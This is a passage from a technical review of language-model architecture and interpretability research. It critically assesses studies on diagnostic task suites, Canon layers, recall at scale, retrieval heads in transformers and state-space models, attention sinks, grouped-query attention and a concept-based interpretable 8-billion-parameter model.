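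Tests on unfamiliar inputs should use cases where competing explanations give different answers. For brackets, these include new arrangements and deeper nesting. An explanation should also reproduce the model's mistakes, because a simplified version that makes fewer mistakes than the model describes it poorly.

Researchers should write down what they expect before they inspect the model or run the test, because anyone who looks at enough parts is likely to find a match by chance. If each of the 48 heads in the sharpened flip-flop model independently had a 5% chance of resembling the expected pattern, there would be about a 91% chance that at least one did. The bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues provides stronger evidence than a match found this way because it led to correct predictions of new errors. Predicted errors are especially informative because almost any explanation of an accurate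 model will predict its correct answers.

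## Observations of larger models

Most of the repairs and readable models described so far were tested at well under a billion parameters. To check whether the results hold at larger sizes, researchers can train matched pairs of large models, which is expensive, or study models that companies have released. Matched pairs can isolate the effect of one change, but released models usually differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can only suggest what a change does.

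### Predicting perplexity from small tasks

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores on diagnostic tasks predict the perplexity of much larger language models. Their suite, called MAD (mechanistic architecture design), has six tasks. Three are versions of associative recall: the ordinary one, one with keys and values several tokens long, and one with irrelevant tokens mixed in. The others are copying selected tokens, compressing a sequence into a single token, and memorising a fixed table. They scored 21 architectures, each two blocks deep. They gave all the recurrent models the same state size and counted only the best run from a grid of training settings.

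They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each compute budget, they tried different combinations of model size and training data to find the lowest perplexity an architecture could reach.

MAD scores predicted this perplexity best among variants of a single architecture. Poli and colleagues improved Hyena in several steps, for instance by alternating it with attention layers, and the variants with higher MAD scores had lower perplexity at every compute budget. A similar test on Mamba compared only the original with one hybrid, so it adds little evidence. The relationship was noisier across different families of architecture. Memorisation scores did not predict perplexity, probably because the architectures hardly differed on that task.

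Many of the 500 models were different sizes of the same architecture, so the correlation rests on far fewer than 500 independent comparisons. Later papers have treated it as more settled than it is. *ZeroS* (2026), which proposes a form of linear attention, calls MAD a reliable predictor of large-scale performance, and Dubinin and colleagues also cite its ranking of architectures as predictive. But the language models ranked differently depending on whether they were trained on word fragments or single bytes, so one MAD ranking can't be right for both. Poli and colleagues found that the transformer did worse than every alternative, including those without attention, when they trained the models on bytes.

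On the suite, architectures that alternated different kinds of layer scored 8.1% higher on average than uniform ones. This design also helped in the larger language models, where hybrids of Hyena and attention had lower perplexity than models that used only one of them. Hybrids with 25% attention layers did best.

### Canon layers at 8 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu used artificial tasks to develop Canon layers, which mix each token with the three before it. In ordinary pretraining with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the layers' benefit was mostly undetectable. *Physics of Language Models* reports that changing the random seed alone shifted accuracy by 2–4%, while the architectures differed by only 1–2%.

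The 2026 follow-up, *Physics of Language Models*, used at least ten times as many tokens and better data. Allen-Zhu trained 16 transformers, half of them with Canon layers. The table gives the better result from two learning rates. The last column shows how much less text the Canon version needed to reach the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
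|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

In all four settings, the worst Canon run beat the best ordinary run on the 13-benchmark average. The improvement therefore looks real, although the method's inventor ran the tests and used one seed. The estimates of token savings are less precise, because MMLU scores moved by 2–3 points between checkpoints. With faster code, Canon layers lengthened each training step by only 2.1–3.3%, so the 28% token saving at the largest size would cut training time by about 26%.

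However, the gain can't be attributed to Canon layers alone. The Canon models also applied rotary position codes (RoPE) to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions, while the ordinary models applied them to all.

Allen-Zhu also trained 48 linear recurrent models, all with a short convolution. These included improved versions of GLA and Gated DeltaNet with equal state sizes and numbers of parameters. Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet scored 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than GLA on the benchmark average. With them, the difference was at most 0.3 points. Allen-Zhu suggests that the delta rule may do little more than mix neighbouring tokens, which fits what Boesch and Wee found in tiny recall models. But these benchmarks don't isolate state tracking, and the models used β between 0 and 1, so the result doesn't test the wider range that repairs parity. Gated DeltaNet also still scored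 a point higher on MMLU at 8 billion parameters.

Canon layers helped GLA less as model size increased, saving 62% of the tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion. The savings did not decline with size in the transformers.

### Recall and chains of reasoning at scale

The larger recurrent models still had recall problems. In Allen-Zhu's test, the input contains five people's birth years, with unrelated text in between, and ends with a question about one of them. Guessing among the five years would score 20%. The table gives the results at 8 billion parameters.

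| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Linear recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | At most 50.2% |

Storing five names and years takes only a small fraction of the recurrent state, so the models weren't running out of memory. A popular test that hides one odd sentence in a long text didn't reveal the problem, since every model scored at least 99.4% at 500 tokens. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the odd sentence is easier to retain because it stands out, unlike ordinary facts.

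The largest benefit of Canon layers in small models did not appear in larger ones. On Depo, small transformers with Canon layers could follow chains of 8 or 16 steps. Allen-Zhu tested the large models on chains of only two steps. The input gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Almost every model scored near the 33.3% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared after 500 tokens of unrelated text.

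The small models had trained on many chains, but ordinary text apparently contains too few useful examples. Depo therefore measures how well an architecture learns a skill from suitable data, but doesn't predict whether a model trained on web text will have that skill.

### What published models have adopted

Some of these repairs now appear in published models, according to Allen-Zhu. Qwen3-Next alternates attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, and Jamba alternates it with Mamba layers. Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba2 in parallel. Two much larger models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have added short convolutions to the outputs of their attention and feed-forward layers. Inkling also applies them to attention keys and values, while Marin applies them to the keys but not the values.

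Adoption shows that developers considered a design worth using, perhaps because it was faster. It doesn't show what the design contributed. A delta-rule layer may also lack the wider range of β that repairs parity.

### A few heads that retrieve

In hybrid models, a minority of attention layers may be enough because retrieval depends on only a few heads. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied how pretrained models answer multiple-choice questions. If a question asks for the capital of Italy, and option A is Paris and option B is Rome, the model has to know the answer and also find the letter that goes with it.

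Bick and colleagues found that two kinds of head share this task. A gather head collects each option's letter and text at its last token, usually a line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head compares these summaries and copies information from the right one to the position where the model answers. Here, the aggregate head would give most of its weight to the line break after "Rome" and retrieve the B.

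To find the heads, the researchers removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer. Its scores on knowledge tests fell steadily, but its MMLU score held up until they removed a particular layer. They then took the smallest version that still did well and disabled all but one head in each of its last two layers. With those heads disabled, it scored 66% on MMLU. Disabling either remaining head reduced this to about 25%, the level of guessing, while the knowledge scores barely changed.

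This result overstates how much the complete model depends on one head, because the pruning had removed the alternatives. The complete Llama's accuracy at recall from a list of 20 pairs was 85.6%. It fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

In a broader experiment, the researchers disabled the most important retrieval heads in several complete models. These included Llamba, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama, and Zamba2, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. In Zamba2, they disabled only attention heads.

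| Model | MMLU, all heads | 10 heads disabled | 20 disabled | 30 disabled | Knowledge, all heads → 30 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 60.3% | 53.1% | 32.2% | 29.9% | 60.5% → 58.0% |
| Llama-8B | 68.1% | 61.9% | 38.1% | 38.7% | 68.5% → 64.4% |
| Llamba-3B | 52.5% | 42.6% | 41.3% | 41.2% | 63.8% → 62.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 60.7% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% → 68.2% |
| Zamba2-7B | 65.1% | 63.0% | 57.3% | 54.0% | 70.6% → 67.3% |

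The knowledge scores act as a control, and their small decline suggests that the heads mainly perform retrieval. Disabling 20 heads also reduced Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 27.3% to 9.4%.

Bick and colleagues conclude that SSMs spread retrieval over many weaker heads. Llamba-8B fits this description, but Llamba-3B lost almost ten points from the first ten heads, more than Llama-3B did. Plots of how strongly each position influences another also support the conclusion, since they were smoother in the SSMs and often included tokens next to the right one.

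Arora and colleagues found different retrieval mechanisms in small transformers and small Mamba models. Bick and colleagues found the same gather and aggregate steps in large models of both kinds, and attribute the difference to the earlier study's shallow models and artificial tasks. The two findings do overlap, though, because the convolution in the small Mamba models also linked keys to values before the SSM retrieved them, within a single layer.

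Retrieval is a less certain explanation for why SSMs do badly on MMLU. At all three sizes, Allen-Zhu's recurrent models without Canon layers beat the ordinary transformer on MMLU but were worse at recalling birth years from longer inputs. Recurrent models can evidently learn to match answers with letters when the question is short.

### Where to put the attention layers

If aggregation is the hard part for an SSM, a hybrid model should rely on its attention layers for it. Bick and colleagues tested this in Zamba2-7B by preventing nine attention heads from retrieving information at the final position. The unchanged Mamba2 layers could not make up for the loss, and MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%.

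Another experiment added attention to an SSM. Each layer of a Llamba model was first trained separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama, and the layers were then assembled without being trained together. The assembled model scored 64% on knowledge tasks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Replacing a single layer with the original from Llama usually made little difference or lowered the MMLU score, but replacing layer 17 raised it to 50%. Replacing just one aggregate head in that layer raised it to 44%, and replacing two gave the same 50% as replacing the whole layer.

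This is good evidence for keeping attention in the layers with strong aggregate heads when converting a transformer into a hybrid. But even the best replacement closed only half of the gap to Llama, so the rest must have another cause, perhaps errors that build up when the layers are trained separately.

Bick and colleagues also recommend placing attention near the middle when training a hybrid from scratch. The important heads were in layers 16 and 17 of 32 in Llama and Llamba, and in layers 35 and 36 of 64 in Falcon-Mamba, another SSM. The Llamba result adds little support for the recommendation because Llamba learned from Llama. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical hybrids with attention near the start, middle or end.

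### Attention sinks

Even good retrieval heads sometimes put weight on tokens that contain nothing useful. Bick and colleagues observed this in both gather and aggregate heads. Such tokens are called attention sinks, and the first token of the input is a typical one.

Softmax encourages attention sinks because its weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. If the first token has a value vector close to zero, the head can attend to it and add almost nothing to the running total. That token then looks important in a plot of attention weights even though it has little effect.

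An output gate gives the head another way to do nothing. The model computes a number g between 0 and 1 and multiplies the head's output by it. When g is 0, the head contributes nothing wherever it attends. Another solution adds a learned term b to the softmax:

weightᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

Here sᵢⱼ is the usual attention score. The extra term takes a share of the weight but has no value vector, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one. Suppose b is 5 and ten tokens all score 0. Ordinary softmax would give each of them 10%, but with the extra term the ten together get only about 6%. If one of them scores 10 instead, it gets more than 99%, so the head can retrieve normally when it finds a match.

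Both changes remove the need for a sink, but neither guarantees that a trained model won't use one. With the extra term, low total weight in an attention plot shows directly that a head is inactive. With a gate, the plot may show strong attention even when the head contributes nothing, so a reader also needs the gate's value.

Fewer sinks would make the plots tidier, but tidier plots alone wouldn't show that the model is easier to interpret. Bick and colleagues tested neither change. Researchers could test interpretability by training matched models with and without each change, then asking people to predict from the plots what happens when a head is disabled.

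### Does sharing keys and values concentrate circuits?

Many language models now use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that this sharing also makes circuits easier to study. The paper compares the Pythia models, which use ordinary multi-head attention, with the Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention.

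The measure is the number of heads one must disable, starting with the most important, to remove 80% of the model's performance on a task. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, continuing a repeated pattern (induction), and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Couldn't do the task | 135 |
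| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The differences are large for induction and facts. (For facts in the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text gives eight heads instead of one.) But Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The fact prompts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen answered questions. The comparison therefore can't show that grouped-query attention caused the concentration. Showing that would require training the same model with each kind of attention and keeping everything else fixed.

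The count also favours grouped queries, because disabling one shared set of keys and values affects every query head that uses it. That is six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two models. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has only two such sets, so a single intervention can disable half of a layer's attention.

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both indirect objects and facts was in the first attention layer. It may do something that almost every task needs, in which case disabling it would break the model without revealing a circuit for either task. Venkatesh disabled heads in other layers as a control and found no such damage, but this doesn't rule out a general role for the first layer. Measuring the loss on unrelated text after disabling the critical head would help test this. Even if the head is specific to these tasks, the count would show only how concentrated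 the circuit is, and the head might still be hard to describe.

### A model built around named concepts

The company Guide Labs has tried to design a large model to be readable from the start. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of predicting one token at a time. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the model and reports the company's own tests of it.

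A concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer. As Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain, it gives every concept an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned vector. The module adds up the vectors, weighted by their activations, and the output layer turns the sum into a score for each possible token. Concept i therefore contributes

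wᵢ(vᵢ·u)

to a token's score, where wᵢ is the activation, vᵢ is the concept's vector and u is the output layer's vector for that token. If a legal concept has an activation of 0.8 and vᵢ·u is 2 for the word "court", it adds 1.6 to that word's score. Setting the activation to 0 removes exactly 1.6.

To teach the model named concepts, Guide Labs built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model has to learn which tokens express each concept. If it gives a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the probability that the concept appears at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, and training compares this figure with the passage's label. The model also learns concepts without labels, and a training penalty discourages these from duplicating the named ones.

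Guide Labs reports four measures of readability:

- how accurately the model detects the named concepts
- how well it separates named concepts from unnamed ones
- how much of each prediction passes through concepts instead of a leftover term
- how closely the concept vectors match their labels

Guide Labs says that all four improved as it trained models with more compute. But in the 2025 post, Ismail and colleagues reported that concept detection stayed flat as models grew, so the claim of steady improvement needs an independent check. Because Guide Labs designed the model, the labels and the measures, a stronger test would have outside researchers ask people to predict the model's behaviour from its concepts.

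The reported overhead is far lower than that of weight-sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters. In matched experiments with and without the module, Guide Labs found a small, fixed penalty that didn't grow with scale. It also used small models to predict Steerling's loss to within 0.11 nats, or about 12% in perplexity, but that error is too large to rule out a small penalty that grows with scale.

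On benchmarks, Steerling came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison can't show how much readability lowered Steerling's scores, because those models also differed from it in data and training methods.

A score can be divided exactly among concepts, but this explains only the last step. An ordinary transformer with billions of parameters still computes the activations, and the concept module doesn't show how. If the legal concept is active in a passage about cooking, the module shows how much it affected each word, but not why the transformer activated it.
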